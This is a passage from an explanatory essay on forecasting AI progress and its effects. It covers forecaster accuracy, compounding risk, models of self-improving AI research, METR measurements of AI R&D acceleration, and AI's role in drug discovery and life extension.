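The 2022 tournament on existential risk is a newer test. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

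The same people expected too much of green technology, so they were not prejudiced against new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the fuel Haldane had hoped for, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50.

Individual participants did no better overall than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen.

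Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, although the institute had hoped that good short-term forecasters would share a view of the long term. The underestimates of AI are still relevant, because much of the disagreement about this century concerns timing. They are a reason to doubt very late dates for powerful AI, but they provide little evidence about whether it would kill anyone.

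More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%, and both figures already look low.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

Even a good forecaster can make mistakes when converting a yearly risk into a risk per century. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year. The chance of avoiding war is 0.99 in any one year and 0.99^100, or about 0.366, over a century, so the chance of at least one war in that time is about 63.4%. In general, a yearly risk of *f* over *T* years gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

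| Yearly risk | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

Tetlock and colleagues describe two common mistakes in estimating risk over long periods. Some people add the yearly risks, which turns 1% a year into certainty after a century. Others average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is still 1%. Most of their forecasters raised their estimates over longer periods, but not by enough.

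In the nuclear war forecasts, the specialists and the other forecasters seem to agree about the century but disagree greatly about the next decade. The specialists gave an average chance of 5% over ten years, which compounds to 40% over a century, and their average answer for the century was also 40%. The other forecasters gave 13% for ten years, which compounds to 75%, but they gave only 42% for the century.

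The formula is exact only if the annual risk stays constant and each year is independent of the others. AI risk may well change over time. In a scenario of rapid progress, the LEAP panel's median estimates of the risk are 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which works out to about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards. Extending the earlier rate to the end of the century would overstate the risk the panel expects.

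Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the estimate for a century. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it averages 1%. The risk over a century is then about 43%, half of the 86.7% that a 2% yearly risk would give. A yearly risk known to be 1% would give 63%. Past events often don't show which yearly figure is right. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 5% from 1997 to 2022, there would still have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war.

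### Does the spread of predictions make them worthless?

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks we can learn little about the world from such forecasts, which she says are "all over the place because we are clueless". In a passage from her book *Prophecy* (2026), quoted in The Irish Times, she compares two groups. Nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1% (their figure for extinction was 0.38%).

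Some of that spread comes from comparing different questions, but the groups also disagree. If the first group's risk were constant from 2023, its 30.5% by 2200 would mean about 15% by 2100. That is still seven times the second group's 2.1%, even though the first group was forecasting a deadlier event.

But disagreement doesn't prove that everyone is clueless. Tetlock's forecasters disagreed about which countries would build nuclear weapons, and the specialists turned out to know more. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which requires some predictions to be better than others. Her objection is stronger for AI catastrophe because nobody has a record that shows whom to believe. Treating either 0.38% or 30.5% as a measurement would be a mistake.

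How much this matters depends on the decision. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 31 million expected deaths among people alive now, enough to justify a good deal of safety work. The estimate matters more when choosing between faster cures and a lower risk of catastrophe, because someone who believes the low figure might reasonably accept a risk that someone who believes the high one would refuse.

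Véliz also argues that these forecasts may frighten people into giving more power to those who promise safety but don't deserve that power. This could happen even if the forecasts were accurate.

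## How fast could technology grow, and why is the pace hard to predict?

Yearly growth compounds, as yearly risk does, but its total isn't capped at 100%. An economy that grows by 2% a year, roughly the recent pace of rich countries, is less than three times as large after 50 years. At 10% a year, it is 117 times as large.

| Yearly growth | Size after 50 years | Size after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
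| 2% | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 5% | 11 times | 131 times |
| 10% | 117 times | 13,800 times |

Growth often swings by three percentage points from one year to the next without changing most people's lives. Over a century, however, an economy growing 2% a year becomes 7 times its current size, while one growing 5% a year becomes 131 times its current size. A small error in the assumed growth rate can therefore make a forecast for 2126 badly wrong, even if everything else in it is right.

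Past growth supports the lower estimates in the table. Some of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Anyone who expects it has to explain what would change, and the usual explanation is that AI would do the research, including the research that improves AI.

### When AI improves AI

The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965 and named it the intelligence explosion. Economists often model it with one equation:

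dA/dt = kA^*r*

Here A is a measure of AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent *r* sets how strongly that speed depends on AI's current capability.

If *r* is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it grows, so A grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. If *r* is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth slows. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite on a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Hardly anyone expects real capability to become infinite, so something missing from the model would have to slow growth before then.

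Small changes in *r* make an enormous difference. Suppose A starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously.

| *r* | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,100 | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion | Infinite |

After ten years the three versions are so close that a rough measure of AI capability could easily fail to distinguish them, but decades later they describe completely different worlds. This is one reason we can't settle an argument about 2076 with a good record of recent progress.

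The value of *r* depends on how research works. In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory, two effects slow research. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. New ideas also get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Jones's equation is dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and falls as duplication gets worse, while β is above 0 and rises as ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows down because the exponent on A, 1 − β, is below 1.

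AI changes the result because better software also provides more researchers, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI can do research as well as a person, a company with computing power C can run a research staff of size L = CA, where A measures how efficiently the AI uses computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation and holding C constant gives *r* = 1 + λ − β, so growth speeds up whenever λ is larger than β.

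For example, if λ is 0.6, doubling the research staff makes progress 52% faster. Suppose β is 0.4, so that each doubling of efficiency slows the percentage gains made by a staff of fixed size by 24%. The larger staff more than makes up for this, and growth speeds up by 15% with each doubling. If β is 0.8, growth slows by 13% instead. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that behavior near this borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences, while the available measurements are rough and noisy. He also notes that the model covers only the number of AI researchers. Real systems could also become more intelligent, which would strengthen the feedback.

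### The time each cycle takes

In the equation with A^*r*, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. For instance, if the speed of progress is proportional to A × log(A), A eventually outgrows every exponential but is still finite on every date.

His larger correction comes from treating progress as a series of steps. A company designs a model, trains it, tests it and then uses it to help build the next one. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are. An asymptote would require the time per cycle to approach zero.

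The length of each cycle must also approach zero quickly enough for there to be an asymptote. If the cycles take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote. If each cycle takes half as long as the last, the total is finite. The gain from each cycle matters much less, because even small, shrinking gains are enough if they add up without limit.

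Suppose the first cycle takes 16 months, each later one takes half as long as the last, and every cycle doubles AI's capability. In a second case, cycles stop shrinking at one month, perhaps because training and testing a new model can't go any faster.

| Cycles completed | Capability | Month reached with no minimum | Month reached with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 31 | 31 |
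| 6 | 64 times | 31.5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 31.97 | 36 |
| 17 | 131,072 times | 31.9998 | 43 |

With no minimum, infinitely many cycles finish by month 32. With the one-month minimum, growth settles into one doubling a month, or 4,096-fold a year. With a four-month minimum, it would settle at eightfold a year. The length of the minimum therefore makes a huge difference, even though growth doesn't become infinite at a finite date in either case.

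Ord thinks it very unlikely that improvement cycles can become arbitrarily short. Some already take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, but they would probably run out of improvements quickly if the model stayed the same. Better training methods take months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over from human researchers, then settle into a faster exponential and finally level off.

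AI might level off far above human ability or not far above it. Ord lists several possible limits, including the physics of silicon chips and a shortage of training data for skills that people can't easily put into words. His paper makes a literal singularity seem less likely, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about speed, because he says that even if AI only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

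### Bottlenecks and slow diffusion

Faster AI research would not speed up everything else equally. Steps that people can't speed up much, called bottlenecks, limit the whole process. Suppose AI does half of all work at almost no cost, and the people it replaces move into the other half. If every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, total output can at most double. A doubling spread over 20 years adds about 3.5% a year to growth, and the boost then ends unless AI takes over more of the work.

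| Share of work AI does | Largest possible rise in output | Yearly boost if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

If the work humans still do limits output, raising the automated share of work from 90% to 99% multiplies output as much as raising it from zero to 90%. A forecaster who thinks AI will do "almost everything" may therefore expect ordinary or explosive growth, depending on what "almost" leaves out. Real economies are more flexible than this example, since people can often buy more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. AI might also make the remaining human work more productive.

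Diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, takes time even where no bottleneck is permanent. It is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both of these from adoption. A laboratory can make a sudden advance, but companies still have to reorganize work, train staff and decide when to trust the product. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around electricity, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's importance with that of electricity and the internet, and they expect people and institutions to have time to adapt.

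Many economists reason the same way. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, some noted that electricity, cars and personal computers were widely used for decades before productivity rose much. Others pointed out that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build.

People who expect faster change reply that AI can help with its own adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. Companies that wanted computers had to find technicians, security experts and specialist software, but a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself and even plan employee training. The essay gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within three years of being able to do 90% of it, and a 50% chance within ten. It considers regulation the strongest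 argument for a longer delay.

The same essay predicts that AI will surpass the best human experts in most fields about four years after reaching that 90% level, probably before the earlier systems have spread through the economy. This limits the argument from slow diffusion, because an AI company can use its own model for research on the day it finishes training, even if a hospital takes ten years to adopt a new system. Slow adoption elsewhere would hold back AI research mainly by reducing the money available for it.

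Fisher and Severini put the opposing forces into a simple model. New bottlenecks appear as an economy becomes more complex, and innovations remove them. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier. A bottleneck in one industry can also slow others that depend on it. The model is useful for classifying forecasts, but not for choosing between them, because it provides no common unit for counting bottlenecks and innovations.

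Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, puts the actual growth of worldwide research effort at less than 5% a year. These figures come from different sources and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that human researchers alone are barely keeping progress steady.

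### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would change this balance suddenly. By their estimate, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of more than tenfold a year. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar figure by multiplying gains from cheaper hardware, larger investment and better algorithms.

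Suppose AI is already doing as much research as all humans combined, and the amount it does then grows tenfold in a year while human research stays the same. Total research effort would be 5.5 times as large. Human effort growing at 5% a year would take about 35 years to increase that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

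A century of progress might still fit into a decade even if ideas get harder to find. If research productivity halved with every 13 years' worth of progress, each new advance would take about 200 times as much effort at the end of the century as at the start. Fitting that century into a decade would require at least ten times more effort still, or about 2,000 times today's level. If effort grew tenfold a year, it would reach that level in a little over three years. Duplicated work would raise the requirement, but the stronger objection is that research also needs experiments, materials and construction, which extra thinking can't always replace. Growth in computing power could also slow long before it has multiplied research effort 2,000-fold.

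MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up some fields more than others. Work that researchers can do by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would accelerate most. Particle physics and drug development would accelerate less because they depend on slow or expensive experiments.

Human decisions would also lag. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice. Institutions also have fixed timetables, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead.

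MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions change slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to hold back the technology's effects, while MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that the technology will advance faster than institutions can adapt. Each side is probably right about some uses of AI. A diagnostic system can't help a hospital's patients until the hospital adopts it, but attackers can use AI against the hospital even if it has adopted none.

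### Evidence that AI is speeding up

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

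Three years contain exactly ten such doublings. If the trend continued, a 27-hour horizon would grow 1,024-fold, to about 14 years of full-time human work. But if each doubling took 10% longer, it would grow only about 545-fold.

An independent check suggests that the trend is fairly solid over the period METR has measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current rate of improvement, an error of that size would shift forecast dates by just over four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks.

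However, the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models had passed the two-to-30-minute range by March 2025, so it can't explain the progress since then.

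A more serious concern is that the tests may not resemble real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a real-world horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of the 27 hours in METR's tests. If that ratio stayed fixed, performance on real work would lag the tests by only 11 months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. His evidence covers only four months at one company, but it comes from actual research.

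Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found a similar imbalance in its April report, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train AI by trial and error. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

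METR staff also looked for the feedback loop directly, spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic to study internal data and interview researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and it is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. For now, AI mostly helps human researchers and does little research entirely on its own.

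Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the evidence might show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. The speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

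Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than this. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the overall pace of progress might only double. If AI did 55% of the company's research work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the total time would fall by about half. Speeding up that 55% further would save little more time.

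METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

### Can AI do the research itself?

The loop could run at machine speed only if AI chose research questions and invented new methods as well as helping with experiments. A later post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, one of its replies to forecasts of explosive progress, argues that AI agents can't yet do such open-ended research.

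*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test based on two unpublished papers. Researchers gave agents each paper's main question, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The pace also depends on cost. METR compared AI agents with the volunteers who compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spend about $2,500 worth of time on each 1% improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best agents were better value than people on budgets of up to about $3,300, but worse value above that. The training method was already highly optimized when the agents started, so further gains were hard to find.

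These tests are small, and companies have since released better models, so they are weak evidence about 2030. But they cover the part of research that AI must master for the fastest forecasts to come true. Their results also fit METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgment.

The mathematical results of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are the strongest evidence on the other side. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof that one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has solutions that become infinite in finite time. They also mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI's systems. These results make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know, or that its progress must stop near human level.

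These mathematical results are weaker evidence about how quickly the rest of science will move, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check many proofs within hours. The test based on two unpublished papers is some evidence against Christiano's view that machine learning research could surge in the same way, since the agents did all the engineering but didn't produce research that the papers' authors accepted.

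Forecasters have nevertheless been too cautious more often than too bold about AI's recent progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI's best score on a difficult programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, although this meant solving only five of 15 problems. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

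### What the disagreement depends on

People who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree greatly about its effect on the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists about a rapid scenario in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive by 2030, and robots could do nearly all industrial work faster than people. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to reality. Their median forecast for US economic growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year under this scenario, compared with 2.5% with no assumption about AI.

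That extra percentage point would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050, which is still a small effect for machines that could do most jobs better than people. Slow adoption can't easily explain it. Even if AI spread as slowly as personal computers did, it would be reaching most workplaces around 2050, 20 years after the scenario begins, and growth should then be unusually high. The forecast makes more sense if economists expect lasting bottlenecks. Some also expected an aging population, political conflict or people leaving work to cancel out part of the gain.

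The economists' 80% range for annual economic growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%. After 50 years, the economy would be 1.6 times as large at 1% growth and 29 times as large at 7%. Even if rapid AI progress were certain, most of the uncertainty about economic growth would therefore remain. A statistical analysis by Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

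Surveys of AI researchers also show a large gap between when they expect machines to be able to do all human work and when they expect machines to actually do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the most recent large survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. In theory, a machine that could do every task better than a person could also do every job, so much of this 69-year gap must reflect expected delays in adoption or the way the questions were asked. The estimates are also unstable. In a survey a year earlier, the median dates were 2060 and 2164.

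For AI research, the main unknowns are whether AI's skill at problems whose answers can be checked will extend to choosing good research directions, and how short the cycle from one model to the next can become. If people still have to make the important choices, research may become only a few times faster, however quickly machines write code. Progress also depends on computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and software would still cut the cost of running a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This would not guarantee new abilities, however. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows whether capability rises in proportion to computing power or only by a fixed step each time computing power grows tenfold.

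The length of an AI company's improvement cycle is one of the easier unknowns to measure, and Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report it. Shrinking cycles would give outsiders an early sign that human researchers were no longer setting the pace, though they would not prove that an explosion was coming.

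## What happens to medicine and to biological risk if AI speeds up biology?

Biological research is hard to speed up because researchers have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond to treatment. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years depends on getting around these delays. The same progress could help someone cause a pandemic, and developing a weapon may not involve the delays that slow new medicines.

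### Why Amodei expects a century of progress in a decade

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure living things or alter them precisely. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He adds that the same few people often make several such discoveries, sometimes in small projects that nobody else thought promising. He concludes that hundreds more are possible if someone is clever enough to make the connection.

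If Amodei is right, millions of AI scientists could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. They would have to do nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and running them through lab robots or human assistants. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so teams could pursue them at the same time. But some build on earlier results, and experiments take time and often need repeating. Amodei is therefore very skeptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, although he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

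The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks. In the 1980s CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, was one of many unexplained features of bacteria, and a brilliant biologist could have spent a career on the wrong ones. Scientists who make several big discoveries may also have better laboratories than their rivals. AI could follow up thousands of curiosities where a person has time for one, but each would need experiments, so the supply of laboratories might limit progress before intelligence did.

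### A drug's route from target to approval

A new drug usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that is involved in a disease. Chemists design a drug to act on the target, then test it on cells and animals. Three phases of human trials follow, and a regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. The trial figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

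| Step | Usual length and pass rate | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target, design a molecule | Often several years | Most of the work | Laboratory checks |
| Cell and animal tests | Months to years | Choosing which tests to run | Growing cells, observing animals |
| Phase 1: 20 to 100 people | Several months, 70% pass | Choosing doses | Waiting for side effects |
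| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years, 33% pass | Choosing suitable patients | Waiting for patients to respond |
| Phase 3: 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years, 25 to 30% pass | Finding patients, analyzing data | Recruiting and treating patients |
| Regulator's review | Usually about a year | Preparing and checking documents | Human judgment and fixed procedures |

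Suppose developing a drug takes 12 years, five of them before human trials. If AI reduced those five years to zero, the drug would still take seven years, more than half the usual time. A tenfold speed-up would require the entire process to take about 14 months.

Companies report smaller savings today. *AI is finding drugs faster* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Insilico Medicine, a drug company built around AI, takes 12 to 18 months on average to choose a molecule ready for the last tests before human trials. The company says this traditionally takes 2.5 to 4 years. By its figures, AI saves one to three of the 12 years.

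Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a large trial to tell such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients they need falls roughly with the square of the benefit, so a drug with five times the effect might need only one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He assumes a delay of about a year for each highly effective drug.

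The vaccine trials of 2020 were unusually easy to speed up, though. So many people were catching the virus that researchers could soon see whether the vaccines worked, and governments paid for factories before the results came in. Researchers can't show within a year that a drug prevents dementia 20 years later, however good the drug is, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the benefit. Amodei hopes AI will produce better animal and cell models for this purpose.

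Trial length matters because drugs often fail and researchers learn from the failures. Researchers could complete up to ten rounds of one-year trials in a decade, but only one round if each drug took seven years of trials and review. The lessons from that round would come too late to help meet Amodei's deadline.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

Insilico says it used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. The work up to choosing the molecule took about 18 months. The company then tested the drug in 71 patients and published the results in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 ml more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

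A trial that small and short can't show whether the drug works. In September 2026 Insilico gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, which will treat 320 patients for a year each. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after that if everything goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). This last stage would take at least twice as long as finding the target and designing the molecule did.

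Another drug, zasocitinib for psoriasis, is closer to approval. It beat a rival in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*), and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. AIAIAI.FYI found no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of October 2026, but people disagree about what counts as AI-discovered. Zasocitinib's designers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. In September the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a cancer drug from a company whose design system also uses machine learning, so under a looser definition there would be one approved AI-discovered drug.

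AI has not yet clearly improved a drug's chance of working. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of a small sample of AI-discovered drugs. Their success rate was 80 to 90% in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but only about 40% in Phase 2, roughly the same as for other drugs. A later count of 129 AI-enabled drugs, which Heffernan cites, found a Phase 1 success rate of 77.8%, closer to the FDA's usual 70%.

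The later phases matter more. At the FDA's rates, about 6.4% of drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. Raising the Phase 1 rate from 70% to 85% would lift the total only to 7.7%, while doubling the Phase 2 rate would lift it to nearly 13%. That would require AI to predict which targets matter in a sick person. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said in a public discussion with Insilico's chief scientist that researchers have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, City News Service reported.

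OpenAI's protein experiments in November 2026 concern an earlier step. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, some of them involved in cancer or immune disease. A specialized model supplied the chemical sequences, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates, or about 11%, attached to their targets. Eighteen of those successes were on one target, and only one was on another.

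An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates and needs only a few good ones. A biologist can also give a general-purpose model a new task by rewriting the request, without retraining the model. But the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized model, reported higher success rates, though the two tests may not be comparable. Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. A protein that attaches to its target in a dish still has to survive in the body, reach the right tissue and do no harm.

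Better diagnosis could help patients sooner, because it makes better use of existing treatments. In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of a system that starts from a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. It diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very difficult cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could consult reference works. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the scores on 325 emergency cases were 80.3% and 46.8%, and the system also chose cheaper tests.

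These were written simulations based on old records. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a computer program could make up answers missing from the records, and that the study didn't measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft and a Boston hospital plan to test the system next on patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. In April, researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already reported that a different AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

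### Could people live to 150?

Curing one major disease adds little to life expectancy, because people saved from it soon face the others. From about age 30, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Suppose a cure removed a quarter of that risk at every age, which is somewhat more than cancer's share of American deaths. A 68-year-old would then face about the same risk as a 65-year-old does now, and life expectancy would rise by only about three years.

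| Share of the risk of death removed at every age | Years added to life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99.8% | 72 |

To reach Amodei's figure of 150 by curing diseases one at a time, medicine would therefore have to eliminate almost every cause of death. Slowing aging would be much more effective. If the risk of dying after age 30 doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, life expectancy would rise by more than 30 years, a larger gain than would come from removing 90% of the risk at every age.

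*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, examines life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Life expectancy rose by an average of 6.5 years, but the gains slowed over the period. The researchers expect that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men will live to 100, and they consider radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow aging.

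Amodei's hope that people may eventually live as long as they want falls within that exception, because he is counting on treatments for aging that didn't exist during the period Olshansky studied. Past mortality figures show that ordinary medical progress won't be enough for very long lives, but not whether such treatments are possible. Anyone who expects very long lives therefore needs evidence about aging itself.

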